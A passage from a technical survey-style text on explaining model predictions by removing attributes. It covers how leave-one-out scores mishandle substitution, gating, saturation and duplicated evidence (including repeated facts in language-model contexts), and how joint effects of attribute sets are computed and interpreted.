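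In 1 AND 0, the second value forces the output to 0, so the first scores zero. This is *gating*. For example, if a lending model rejects everyone under 18, income scores zero for a 17-year-old applicant. The blocked value may still make the other outcome more likely. If the second value is unknown, a first value of 1 raises the probability of an output of 1 from 0.25 to 0.5, so removing both values changes the prediction less than removing only the second. Gating is usually less misleading than substitution because the blocking attribute gets a nonzero score, and a user who sees it can guess why the others score zero.

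In 1 AND 1, both values are necessary for the output of 1. This *joint necessity* makes the scores too large. With neither value known, the probability of an output of 1 is 0.25. Learning one value raises it to 0.5, and learning the other raises it to 1. Removing one attribute while keeping the other measures only the second, larger increase, so each attribute gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is more than the total increase of 0.75.

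The excess can be much greater. Under the earlier rule that the class is 1 when an odd number of three bits are 1, each bit scores 0.5 for an input that satisfies the rule. The three scores add up to 1.5, but removing all three bits changes the prediction by only 0.5, because the method counts the same joint effect three times. With eight bits, the scores would add up to 4, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

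### What the 2008 authors claimed and what they conceded

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko wrote in 2008 that their method captures dependencies among several attributes. They also named its main weakness, which is that it cannot correctly score attributes when the prediction changes only if more than one of them changes at once. These statements are compatible because they apply to different kinds of dependency. In the three-bit example, no single bit is informative about the class, so a method that compares each attribute separately with the class detects no relationship. Prediction difference analysis gives every bit 0.5 because changing any one of them flips the outcome. The method fails on 1 OR 1, where both values must change before the output does.

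*Explaining by Removing* also describes methods that start with no attribute known, add one and measure the change. These methods miss joint effects in different cases from removal. They would give each value in 1 OR 1 a score of 0.25, but each of the three bits a score of zero. The survey concludes that adding or removing single attributes neglects complex interactions, since either way the score rests on one comparison per attribute. For removal, "neglects" is slightly too strong, because the score includes joint effects, which in 1 OR 1 happen to cancel the attribute's own effect.

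### The objection from 1 OR 1

Kononenko himself soon criticised the method. Štrumbelj and Kononenko imagine asking someone who knows Boolean logic for the result of 1 OR 1. The person answers 1, and still answers 1 when the first value is hidden, so that value seems irrelevant. Hiding only the second value makes it seem irrelevant too. Štrumbelj and Kononenko call this "an incorrect explanation" and blame the "myopic" practice of ignoring one value at a time, which they say fails most clearly when there is a disjunction or some other redundancy. They instead consider every subset of the attributes, which gives both values equal positive credit but takes far more work.

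The zeros correctly show that the first value makes no difference once the second is known, and that the second makes no difference once the first is known. It would be a mistake to infer that the two values together make no difference.

*Explaining by Removing* traces the idea of judging something's influence by removing it to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", one of his five methods for inferring causes. Philosophers have long known that this method fails when an outcome has two sufficient causes. If two separate fires could each have burned down a house, removing either one alone would not have saved it, yet few people would say that neither fire contributed.

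For models that answer questions about documents, *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes the reply more precise by separating three questions: whether the answer needs a particular passage, whether it depends on the fact that the passage states, and, if several passages state the fact, which one the model used. Removing one passage answers only the first question, so "unnecessary" is a correct result even for a passage that would have sufficed alone. Removing every passage that states the fact answers the second, but neither test shows which passage the model used.

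This reply justifies the definition but not the usual way of presenting the scores. A hospital that wants to know whether it can drop one of two equivalent tests gets the right answer from a score of zero, but it would make a mistake if it saw two zeros and dropped both. Someone who wants to know why the output was 1 learns nothing from a chart on which every bar has zero length.

### Saturated image classifiers

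In *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, Gu and Tresp call a model *saturated* when several attributes support a class and removing some of them does not change the output. Their example is a classifier that gives a class the probability max(x₁, x₂, x₃), where each attribute is 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1, 0), the probability is 1 and all three attributes score zero, though x₁ and x₂ both support the class. The reason is different for x₃, which cannot affect the maximum because either of the other two attributes already holds it at 1.

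To test for saturation in practice, Gu and Tresp took a photograph of two zebras and made three altered copies, one without a zebra's head and the others without parts of a body. Five networks then gave these probabilities for "zebra":

| Network | Original | Head removed | Part of body removed | Another part removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
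| VGG (16 layers) | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
| Inception v3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| ResNet | 0.9985 | 0.9987 | 0.9975 | 0.9987 |
| DenseNet | 0.9805 | 0.9711 | 0.9900 | 0.9873 |

Every probability changed by less than one percentage point, and two of DenseNet's three probabilities rose. Filling the gaps with random noise led to the same conclusion. The test used only one photograph, but the removed parts were large and distinctive.

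Some of this effect comes from the scale. Gu and Tresp used plain probability differences, which are small near 1 even when the odds change a lot. When VGG's probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.9995, the odds fall from about 10,000 to 1 to about 2,000 to 1. The head's weight of evidence is therefore roughly 2.3 bits, though rounding makes this figure imprecise. For DenseNet, it is about 0.6 bits.

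Gu and Tresp anticipated this point and repeated the test with the networks' *logits*, the raw scores before the softmax. This did not always help, and they report that Inception v3 and ResNet remained saturated. The word "saturation" therefore covers two problems. If the evidence has weakened but the softmax has compressed the change, log odds or raw scores can reveal it. If the remaining evidence fully replaces what the analyst removed, as in the max example, the average output equals the original output and the score is zero on every scale.

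Saturation can also distort the rest of the map. In a photograph of a tiger, prediction difference analysis marked background grass as evidence for "tiger". Gu and Tresp suggest that removing part of the tiger barely lowered the output, so even a small drop from removing grass stood out. The network may instead have learned to associate grass with tigers, and the map alone can't show which explanation is right.

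### Duplicated attributes

Redundancy is easiest to study when one attribute is an exact copy of another, as when a patient's record gives the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. The earlier comparison of models with two such attributes showed that their separate scores depend on how much the model relies on each copy. The table below adds a model that averages the copies, and the last column shows the result of replacing both with a matching pair from the data. As before, both copies equal 1 in this input and in half of all cases.

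| Model's output | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (A + B) / 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A AND B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A OR B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under independent averaging, the separate scores add up to 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0 in the four models, but removing both copies together changes the prediction by 0.5 in every model. The scores for A OR B also depend on the input. When both copies are 0, each copy scores −0.5.

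A decision tree often behaves like the first model, because once it has split on one copy, the second adds no information. A random forest is usually closer to the second model, because each split can choose only from a random selection of attributes, so the forest ends up using both copies. If a table held ten copies and the model averaged them, each would score 0.05. An important attribute could then rank below a minor one because the table records it many times. If a model instead took a majority vote of three copies, each would score zero for this input, because the two unchanged copies would always outvote the changed one.

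Conditional averaging does not solve this problem, because it gives every exact copy a score of zero. Treating the copies as a single attribute and replacing them together with matching values works better. Drawing the two replacements separately would create impossible pairs and give joint scores of 0.75 for A AND B and 0.25 for A OR B.

Exact copies of an attribute in a table are easy to find by checking correlations. Partial copies, or several attributes that jointly reproduce another one, are harder to find and cause a milder version of the same problem.

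### Repeated evidence in a language model's context

The text supplied to a language model often contains the same fact more than once. A company report may give a figure in a chart, repeat it in the text and list it again in a summary. Yuan and colleagues looked for such copies in two standard benchmarks of questions about long documents. For 19.5% of the test questions in one benchmark and 28% in the other, a required fact also appeared outside the places marked as evidence. Two human reviewers found that these counts probably missed some copies and that the true share was nearer a third.

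The researchers then tested four models on questions the models had answered correctly. They covered the marked evidence with grey boxes or, for the text-only model, replaced it with a placeholder. In a separate test, they covered every place that stated the fact. The table gives the share of answers that stayed correct.

| Model | Marked evidence hidden | Every copy hidden | Marked evidence hidden, no known copy |
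| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% | 11% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers survived the first mask but failed when the researchers hid every copy. Removing one passage at a time would miss all of these cases of substitution. Hiding random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers. The first two columns are based on only 25 to 32 answers per model, from questions chosen because a copy was present, so they don't indicate how often the problem arises in ordinary use. Some answers survived even the full mask because the fact was still visible in a figure or a logo.

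Such errors matter when a program acts on the result. EVICT, a published safeguard, hides the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if hiding it makes no difference. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the marked evidence, this rule would withhold 86% of its correct answers to the questions with copies. The answers with the most support in the document would be the most likely to fail.

Deleting random sets of passages, as ContextCite does, reduces the problem. In the same study, a marked passage with copies scored about a third as high as one without copies, but all the copies together scored about as high as the single passage, so the credit was divided among them. A passage with a third of the usual score can still easily drop down the ranking, and the best-placed piece of marked evidence fell from an average rank of 2.7 to 13.

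Facts that a question needs jointly can also substitute for one another. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, studied 51 questions for which a search had returned at least two supporting passages. They scored Qwen-3 8B's answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct ones. Removing one passage lowered the average score by 0.205, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493, about 0.1 more than the sum. For seven questions, neither removal alone did any harm, but removing both did. One of these questions asked for a series of books. The model named the right series when either the article on *Animorphs* or the one on *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles* was removed, but it named a different series when both were. Jain and Vedam call this pattern "complementary", though it is substitution in the sense used here. For about four in five questions, removing both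 passages did no more harm than the more harmful single removal.

Researchers disagree about whether a score of zero for repeated text is a fault. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, consider it a fault, since a program that discards low-scoring sentences could throw away a fact because the document repeats it. When they removed one sentence at a time, duplicated sentences scored near zero, although they measured the effect on a small network trained to judge sets of sentences rather than on a language model's own output.

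Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, take the opposite view. They score each part of a prompt by the information it gives about the next word beyond what the rest of the prompt provides, and they prove that exact duplicates then score zero. They present this as an advantage because repeating an instruction should not make it seem more important. In their example, a traveller hears "turn left" from two people and different directions from a third. They want the first speaker to get most of the credit for the left turn and the second almost none. Their formula can't do this because it treats identical statements alike. Both speakers get zero, which leaves the left turn unexplained. Not rewarding repetition is a reasonable aim, but it requires the copies to share the credit for one statement.

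Parts of a prompt that have no substitute can dominate the scores instead. In one of Sengupta and colleagues' examples, the prompt contained a system instruction, three overlapping passages and a question. Removing one part at a time gave the question 92% of the credit, one passage 8% and the other parts none. The question scored so high because the model could not answer without it, so the score is little help in finding where the answer came from.

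Measuring leave-one-out scores more accurately does not solve the problem. The algorithm of Liaw and colleagues is guaranteed to produce estimates close to the true scores, but when two passages can fully replace each other, both true scores are zero.

A language model may also have learned the fact in training, in which case its memory acts as another copy. That copy remains even if an analyst deletes every other one from the prompt. *Cited but Unused* (2026) examines whether removal scores can show where a model's claim came from. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, and removing the whole context scored between 0.62 and 0.75. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model tested, no better than chance. The paper's explanation is that the model can often produce the same value from another passage or from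 memory, so the drop is small whichever source it used.

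## The cost of removing attributes in combination

Attributes that can substitute for one another score zero unless an analyst removes them together. Removing sets of attributes is harder than removing one at a time because the number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of attributes, each set has many combinations of values to try, and the analyst needs enough data to know which combinations are plausible.

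Suppose a dataset has 30 attributes with 5 possible values each. A set of k attributes has 5ᵏ combinations of values, and exact averaging runs the model on every one. The last column shows the number of model runs if the analyst instead draws 100 combinations at random for each set.

| Removed together | Sets | Combinations per set | Runs, all combinations | Runs, 100 draws per set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
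| One attribute | 30 | 5 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Two | 435 | 25 | 10,875 | 43,500 |
| Three | 4,060 | 125 | 507,500 | 406,000 |
| Any number | 1.07 × 10⁹ | up to 9.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10²³ | 1.07 × 10¹¹ |

The exact total for all subsets is 6³⁰ predictions, because each attribute either stays as it is or takes one of five replacement values. Some of these inputs are repeats, since one of the five is the original value, but skipping the repeats still leaves 5³⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁰. At 1,000 predictions a second, all pairs take 11 seconds, all triples take eight and a half minutes, and all subsets, with repeats included, would take about seven trillion years.

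With sampling, the number of runs per set doesn't depend on the number of value combinations. 100 draws take 100 runs whether the set has two attributes or twenty, though for single attributes and pairs this is more runs than trying everything. But sampling doesn't reduce the number of sets, and 100 draws for each of over a billion sets would still take more than three years at the same speed.

### What "linear scaling" means

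Blücher and colleagues present linear scaling as a major advantage of PredDiff, for both joint and single scores. They compare the number of model runs it needs with the number Shapley methods need. In this comparison, n is the number of attributes and S is the number of draws per set.

| Method | Single attributes | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PredDiff | S for each attribute chosen | S for each pair chosen |
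| KernelSHAP | at least nS | about n²S |
| Exact Shapley values | n! | n! |

KernelSHAP approximates the Shapley values of all the attributes at once, so it can't save work by skipping some of them. KernelSHAP's entry for pairs describes a hypothetical algorithm. The n! in the last row is the number of orders in which the attributes could become known. It overstates the computation needed, because many orders pass through the same sets, and a program that stores its results has to evaluate only the 2ⁿ subsets.

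The computation PredDiff needs grows linearly with the number of attribute sets the user selects. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n attributes, so doubling the attributes from 30 to 60 raises the number of pairs from 435 to 1,770. The computation for all pairs therefore grows quadratically with the number of attributes, as it does for KernelSHAP. Blücher and colleagues acknowledge that this problem affects every measure of interaction. PredDiff's advantage is that a user can test a few pairs without computing the rest.

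In their analysis of handwritten digits, they reduced the computation by grouping the pixels into 4 by 4 patches and measuring only the joint effect of the highest-scoring patch with each of the others. A 28 by 28 picture has 306,936 pairs of pixels but only 1,176 pairs of such patches, and only 48 of those include the highest-scoring patch. The analysis took less than 30 seconds without a graphics processor, even with 600 draws per set. However, grouping hides any joint effects within a patch, and they did not measure how the other patches act together.

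### Sampling noise in single and joint scores

Averaging over S random draws introduces sampling error. Outputs between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, reached when half are 0 and half are 1, so the standard error of the average is at most 0.5/√S, or 0.05 with 100 draws. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws.

An estimate of a joint effect is noisier than an estimate of a single attribute's effect because it requires three averages, one for removing both attributes together and one for removing each alone. If the analyst uses separate draws for each average, the worst-case standard error is √3 times as large, or 0.087 with 100 draws per average.

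Blücher and colleagues reduce this noise in models that predict a quantity by using the same draws for all three averages. The errors then cancel exactly if the two attributes don't interact in the model, and sharing the draws often helps even if they do. In the earlier example of 1 AND 1, the separate scores add up to 1 and the joint score is 0.75, so the gap is 0.25. The table gives the standard error of the estimated gap.

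| Draws | Separate draws | Shared draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

With five separate draws, the noise is larger than the effect. Sharing draws doesn't always help. For a rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two such attributes is 1, the standard error is the same whether the draws are shared or separate.

Blücher and colleagues also compared 5 and 50 draws on a random forest trained on an invented formula with four attributes. When the second attribute is above zero, raising it by 1 adds 5 to the formula's output if the first attribute is positive but only 1 if the first is negative. The second attribute's scores therefore fall into two branches when plotted against its value. Five draws showed the general trend, but separating the branches took more draws. The plot of the joint effect showed the interaction much more directly.

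Testing many pairs makes it harder to tell noise from a real interaction. If none of the 435 pairs in the example interacted and every estimate had the worst-case standard error of 0.087, the largest estimate would typically be about three standard errors from zero, or 0.26. That is as large as the real effect in 1 AND 1. An analyst who tests every pair and reports the strongest should therefore repeat the test on that pair with new draws.

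### Data for joint replacements

More draws reduce the sampling noise, but they can't correct a wrong replacement distribution. Suppose the analyst estimates the distribution for conditional averaging from 200 training cases that match the input closely enough on the remaining attributes. If each attribute has five values, there are an average of 40 cases for each value of one removed attribute, 8 for each combination of two, and fewer than 2 for each combination of three.

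An average can be accurate even with few cases of each combination, but a joint effect may depend on a single combination. Suppose only one combination changes the prediction and all combinations are equally likely. A sample of 100 draws misses that combination 2% of the time for a pair of attributes and 45% of the time for a triple. When the sample misses it, the estimated joint score is zero. If the combination isn't among the 200 matching cases, no number of draws from those cases will produce it.

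Conditional averaging also needs a different distribution for each set, or 435 for all pairs and 4,060 for all triples. A single generative network can supply them all. In one of the methods they use, Blücher and colleagues pass an input repeatedly through an autoencoder and restore the known values after each pass, so that the network gradually fills in the missing ones. The network has to learn how the removed attributes relate to each other as well as to the attributes that stay.

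For classifiers, Blücher and colleagues deliberately break the link between the two removed sets by pairing a value for one with a value for the other from a different draw. They expect this to cause less error than training the generative model on limited data, but they don't measure it. The error could be large when attributes in the two sets are near-copies of each other, since drawing exact copies separately changed the joint score for A AND B from 0.5 to 0.75.

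Independent averaging needs much less data and no second model. An analyst can take the values for all the removed attributes from one randomly chosen training case, which preserves their relationship to each other but not to the remaining attributes.

### Choosing which sets to test

One way to save work is to test combinations of only the attributes with high single scores. Blücher and colleagues found some support for this in five photographs of birds. The largest joint effects were between regions that scored highly on their own, while randomly chosen regions mostly had small joint effects. This pattern is partly a result of the method, because single scores include joint effects.

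Screening by single scores can't find a pair of attributes that both score zero, as happens when both inputs to an OR are 1. Testing each high-scoring attribute together with every other attribute helps somewhat. With three high scorers among 30 attributes, this means testing 84 pairs, and it can reveal gating but not substitution.

Sejong Oh's procedure in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* avoids this problem by ranking the attributes differently. It compares the input x with a background case z from the training data and computes

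d = [f(x) − f(x with zᵢ)] − [f(z with xᵢ) − f(z)]

The first bracket is the effect of attribute i's value in the input being explained, and the second is the effect of the same value in the background case. If the attribute acts independently of the others, the two effects are equal and d is zero. The procedure averages the absolute value of d over many background cases and then tests pairs only among the 12 highest-ranked attributes.

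For the rule C = A₁ AND (A₂ = A₃) and the input (0, 0, 1, 0), all four single scores were zero. The new ranking gives A₁, A₂ and A₃ 0.25 each and A₄ zero, which separates the attributes the model uses from the one it doesn't. The absolute value is needed because the positive and negative values of d would otherwise cancel for A₂ and A₃.

With 30 attributes and 100 background cases, the ranking takes about 9,100 runs by Oh's count, and testing the 66 pairs among the top 12 takes another 6,600. Testing every pair would take about 46,500 runs, including those that remove a single attribute. Oh measured the savings on tree-based models trained on data with five interacting pairs.

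| Attributes | Pairs found, screened | Pairs found, all tested | Seconds, screened | Seconds, all tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 73% | 73% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 77% | 77% | 3.2 | 10.4 |
| 50 | 71% | 71% | 4.0 | 41.0 |
| 100 | 76% | not run | 9.0 | not run |
| 200 | 61% | not run | 14.9 | not run |

All ten interacting attributes were in the top 12 every time, so the procedure missed pairs only in the second stage. Two methods based on Shapley values found between 74% and 84% of the pairs.

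A limit of 12 attributes is enough when ten interact, but real data may have more. In a dataset of house sales with 226 attributes, Oh found that 7% to 17% of the attributes interacted in a typical prediction, depending on the model. That is about 16 to 39 attributes, so a limit of 12 would leave some out.

The pair tests can also fail after a successful ranking. In 1 OR 1 OR 1, all three attributes rank above zero, but every pair test gives zero, because the remaining attribute keeps the output at 1. Only removing all three together changes the prediction.

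The ranking can miss a pair that matters only in a rare context. Suppose the output is 1 when A or B is 1 and ten other conditions also hold, each true half the time. If every value in the input is 1, removing A and B together lowers the prediction by 0.25. But a background case rarely meets all ten conditions, so the average absolute value of d for A is only 1/4,096, and a sample of a hundred background cases would probably show no effect of A.

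### Assuming that few interactions matter

A text of 100 words has about 79 million subsets of five words or fewer, so even a good ranking leaves too many sets to test one by one. Some newer methods assume that only a few interactions between words have much effect and try to find them with a limited number of model runs. They usually replace words with a mask token instead of averaging over substitutes, so that each set needs only one run.

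Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each subset of the words. A term's sign depends on whether the mask hides an even or an odd number of the words in its subset, and its coefficient gives its size. For two words that can substitute for each other, so that the output is 1 unless both are hidden, the formula is

f = 3/4 + s₁/4 + s₂/4 − s₁s₂/4

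where s is +1 for a visible word and −1 for a hidden one. Hiding either word alone changes nothing, yet both words have nonzero coefficients, because the formula describes all the masks and not just those that hide one word.

SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into groups, and the runs give only the total for each group. If few coefficients are large, most groups contain at most one of them. SPEX then shifts the masks systematically. Each shift flips the sign of some coefficients, and the pattern of flips identifies the words involved. An error-correcting code, like those used to send messages over a noisy line, lets the method tolerate some interference from the small coefficients.

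SPEX takes roughly 38,000 runs for a text of 1,000 words with the researchers' settings, whereas testing every pair once would take 499,500. Across three datasets, it predicted the models' outputs on new masks up to 20% more accurately than methods that score words separately. In one document of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

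The method can fail if many interactions matter, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. Several large coefficients then fall into the same group, and their sign patterns overlap.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model runs further by assuming that the interactions are also hierarchical, meaning that an important set of words usually has important subsets. It hides random sets of words, trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's output from which words are hidden, and calculates the coefficients from the trees. Keeping about 200 coefficients was enough to preserve the accuracy. SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs, and ProxySPEX was equally accurate with about a tenth as many.

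To test the assumption, Butler and colleagues removed one member at a time from each of the strongest interactions and checked whether the remaining set was also among the strongest. It was there more than 80% of the time. However, this evidence comes from 20 examples from each of two tasks, and from interactions that SPEX had found.

ProxySPEX did poorly on simulated functions made of ten random five-way interactions and no smaller ones. A tree splits on one attribute at a time, and in these functions no single attribute changes the average output, so the tree has no good first split. Prediction difference analysis would do better here, as it did on the earlier three-bit rule, so it would be useful to run the single removals as well, which take only one extra run per word.

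Users can detect some failures by testing the fitted formula on new masks. But a random mask hides about half the words, almost always between 35 and 65 in a text of 100 words. A formula that is accurate on such masks may be less accurate when only one or two words are missing, which is the case that matters for a prediction difference.

Facts repeated many times are also a problem. If any one of ten passages is enough for the answer, the output changes only when all ten are hidden, which happens in one of every 1,024 random masks on average. A formula that ignores these passages will therefore still score well on the test. The effect is spread over 1,023 tiny coefficients, which violates the assumption that only a few large coefficients matter.

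This effect can look simple or complicated depending on the formula. Some researchers use both AND interactions, which require every word in a set to be present, and OR interactions, which require at least one. A single OR interaction then describes the effect of the ten passages. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) use both kinds in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* and report that a prompt typically yields 50 to 150 interactions. They choose the division between AND and OR to keep the number small, so the count partly reflects the method.

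Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that the strongest 3% to 5% of such interactions nearly reproduced a model's outputs on every possible mask. This is strong evidence for short inputs, where the researchers could check every mask. But even a question of 13 words, including the answer options, has 16,384 possible interactions, so 3% is still about 490.

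The interactions also changed when Qin and colleagues altered the prompt slightly, such as by writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same. An analyst therefore can't safely search one prompt for interactions and reuse the results for a similar prompt.

Searching for interactions sometimes isn't worth the extra evaluations. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the five attention heads (components of a language model) that mattered most for solving arithmetic problems. A method that ignored interactions searched 1,024 heads with 300 evaluations and did about as well as ProxySPEX, which looks for interactions, did with 500 evaluations on 96 heads. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its usual number of evaluations,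 so the result doesn't show that interactions between heads are unimportant.

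## Measuring the interaction between chosen attributes

An analyst who already suspects that two attributes act together has no need to search for interactions. Blücher and colleagues give a formula for the joint effect of two chosen sets of attributes, Y and Z, in a single prediction. Each set can hold one attribute or many, such as all the pixels in a patch, as long as the two sets don't overlap. The formula uses four numbers:

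- f(x), the prediction for the input as it is
- f(x without Y), the average prediction with Y unknown
- f(x without Z), the average prediction with Z unknown
- f(x without Y and Z), the average prediction with both unknown

Removing both sets changes the prediction by a total of

total = f(x) − f(x without Y and Z)

The separate effect of Y is f(x) − f(x without Y), and the separate effect of Z is f(x) − f(x without Z). The joint effect is whatever part of the total these two leave over:

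joint effect = total − effect of Y − effect of Z

= f(x without Y) + f(x without Z) − f(x without Y and Z) − f(x)

The three parts add up to the total by definition, which says nothing yet about what the remainder means. Its meaning comes from the fact that it is zero for any model that only adds up the contributions of Y and Z. Suppose f(x) = g + h, where g doesn't depend on Z and h doesn't depend on Y. Write ḡ for the average of g over replacements for Y, and h̄ for the average of h over replacements for Z. Then

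joint effect = (ḡ + h) + (g + h̄) − (ḡ + h̄) − (g + h) = 0

The terms cancel only if ḡ is the same number in both places, so the replacements for Y must have the same distribution whether or not Z is missing. Independent averaging meets this condition, but ordinary conditional averaging doesn't, because the distribution of Y's replacements depends on Z's value when Z is present.

A model that only adds two attributes, Y + Z, can have a nonzero joint effect when the attributes are correlated. For example, both might have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and both equal 2 in the input. If each replacement is conditioned on the other attribute, it averages 1.8, so each separate effect is 0.2. The effect of removing both is 4, which leaves a joint effect of 3.6. Blücher and colleagues avoid this by conditioning the replacements only on the attributes outside both sets. The separate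 effects are then 2 and 2, and the joint effect is 0. The separate effects in this formula can therefore differ from the attributes' usual conditional scores.

### Two ways to split the same total

In 1 OR 1, with independent inputs that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, each value scores zero when removed alone. Štrumbelj and Kononenko criticized the method for this. The prediction is 1, stays at 1 when either value is removed alone, and falls to 0.75 when both are removed. The joint effect is therefore 1 + 1 − 0.75 − 1 = +0.25. It comes from the one case in four where both replacements are 0.

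Blücher and colleagues also give a second split of the same total, which they call *shielded*. The shielded effect of Y is what Y contributes when Z is unknown:

shielded effect of Y = f(x without Z) − f(x without Y and Z)

For each value in 1 OR 1, the shielded effect is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The two shielded effects add up to 0.5, twice the total of 0.25, so the shielded joint effect is −0.25.

| Split | First value | Second value | Joint effect | Total |
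| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shielded | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The ordinary split measures how much the prediction changes when one of two known values becomes unknown. In 1 OR 1 the prediction doesn't change, so the joint effect is the whole loss from removing both. The shielded split measures how much the prediction changes when one value becomes known while the other stays unknown. In this example, either value alone raises the prediction by 0.25, but learning the second adds nothing, so the joint effect subtracts the 0.25 counted twice.

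The two joint effects always have the same size and opposite signs. For 1 AND 1, where both values are necessary, the ordinary joint effect is −0.25 and the shielded one is +0.25. A reported interaction of +0.25 is therefore ambiguous unless the split is given.

A model of survival on the Titanic shows why both splits are useful. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, explain a random forest's prediction for a two-year-old boy in second class. The forest uses only sex, age and class, and it gives him a 96.4% chance of survival. Their figures imply that the average prediction is 15.2% without his age, 48.4% without his class and 21.8% without either. In percentage points, the two splits are:

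| Split | Age | Class | Joint effect | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | +81.2 | +48.0 | −54.6 | 74.6 |
| Shielded | +26.6 | −6.6 | +54.6 | 74.6 |

Travelling in second class strongly raises the boy's predicted chance of survival when his age is known but slightly lowers it when his age is unknown, so a single score for class can't represent both effects. The effect is negative without his age because most second-class passengers were adults, and the forest predicts a low chance of survival for men in that class.

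The ordinary separate effects are so large because each includes the whole joint effect. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes this as a general property of removing one attribute at a time.

The formula extends to more than two sets if we subtract the effects of all smaller combinations from the total. In 1 OR 1 OR 1, every separate and pairwise effect is zero, and the three-way effect is 0.125. In the earlier three-bit rule, the separate effects add up to 1.5, but the total is only 0.5. The three pairwise effects are −0.5 each and the three-way effect is +0.5, so all the effects together add up to the total.

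### What the number does and doesn't identify

For a model that multiplies two independent attributes, f = c · y · z, the shielded joint effect is

c · (y − average of Y) · (z − average of Z)

The sign of the interaction depends on the input as well as on the coefficient c. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* points out that a term with a negative coefficient can produce a positive interaction. This happens when one value is above average and the other is below.

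The same formula covers every rule with two yes-or-no attributes, because any such rule can be written as a constant, a multiple of each attribute and a multiple c of their product. The coefficient c is −1 for OR, 1 for AND and −2 for exclusive OR, which is 1 when exactly one of the values is 1. With equally likely values, the shielded joint effects are:

| Input | OR | AND | Exclusive OR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
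| 0, 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| 1, 1 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.5 |

Each column is a multiple of the others. Blücher and colleagues find this slightly unintuitive and warn against trusting intuition about the "true" interaction in a simple rule. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, had already shown that AND and OR are both exclusive OR with separate effects added. They use the example to argue that anyone who writes a model as separate effects plus interactions can move amounts between the two without changing any prediction, so the size of an interaction has no meaning until a convention fixes the division.

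A shielded joint effect of −0.25 could therefore come from 1 OR 1, where the values substitute for each other, or from 1 AND 0, where the second value blocks the first. The shielded separate effects differ between the two cases, with +0.25 and +0.25 for 1 OR 1, and +0.25 and −0.25 for 1 AND 0, so it makes sense to report them alongside the interaction. Sejong Oh's labels for substitution and gating are based on a similar comparison.

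The size of the joint effect also depends on how common the values are. If each attribute is 1 in 90% of cases, the joint effect in 1 OR 1 shrinks from 0.25 to 0.01, because the two replacements are rarely both 0. If each is 1 in only 10% of cases, the joint effect grows to 0.81. The rule is OR throughout, so a small joint effect doesn't mean that the model combines the attributes only weakly.

### Dependence that looks like interaction

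For classifiers, Blücher and colleagues use information differences, so the effects are in bits. The earlier model gives a class a probability of 0.8 when two conditions hold and halves it for each one that fails. If the conditions are independent and each holds half the time, averaging out one gives a probability of 0.6, averaging out both gives 0.45, and the joint effect in bits is zero.

Now suppose the conditions agree in 90% of cases, and the analyst draws the two replacements together, as they occur in the data. Removing either condition alone still gives a probability of 0.6, but removing both gives 0.49. The separate effects add up to 0.83 bits and the total effect is 0.71, which leaves a joint effect of −0.12 bits. This joint effect comes from the dependence between the inputs, since the model hasn't changed.

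Blücher and colleagues therefore draw the replacements for Y and Z separately, which brings the average back to 0.45 and the joint effect to zero. This makes the inputs less realistic, as independent averaging does. Each replacement can fit the attributes that stay in place but clash with the other replacement. For example, separate draws for sex and pregnancy can produce a pregnant man.

Separate draws don't always remove the problem. By Blücher and colleagues' definition, the two symptoms in the earlier classifier don't interact, yet with separate draws they have a joint effect of 0.16 bits. A small joint effect in bits is therefore weak evidence that two attributes interact in a classifier.

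### The experiments

Blücher and colleagues first tested the measure on the invented formula mentioned earlier, whose interaction they knew:

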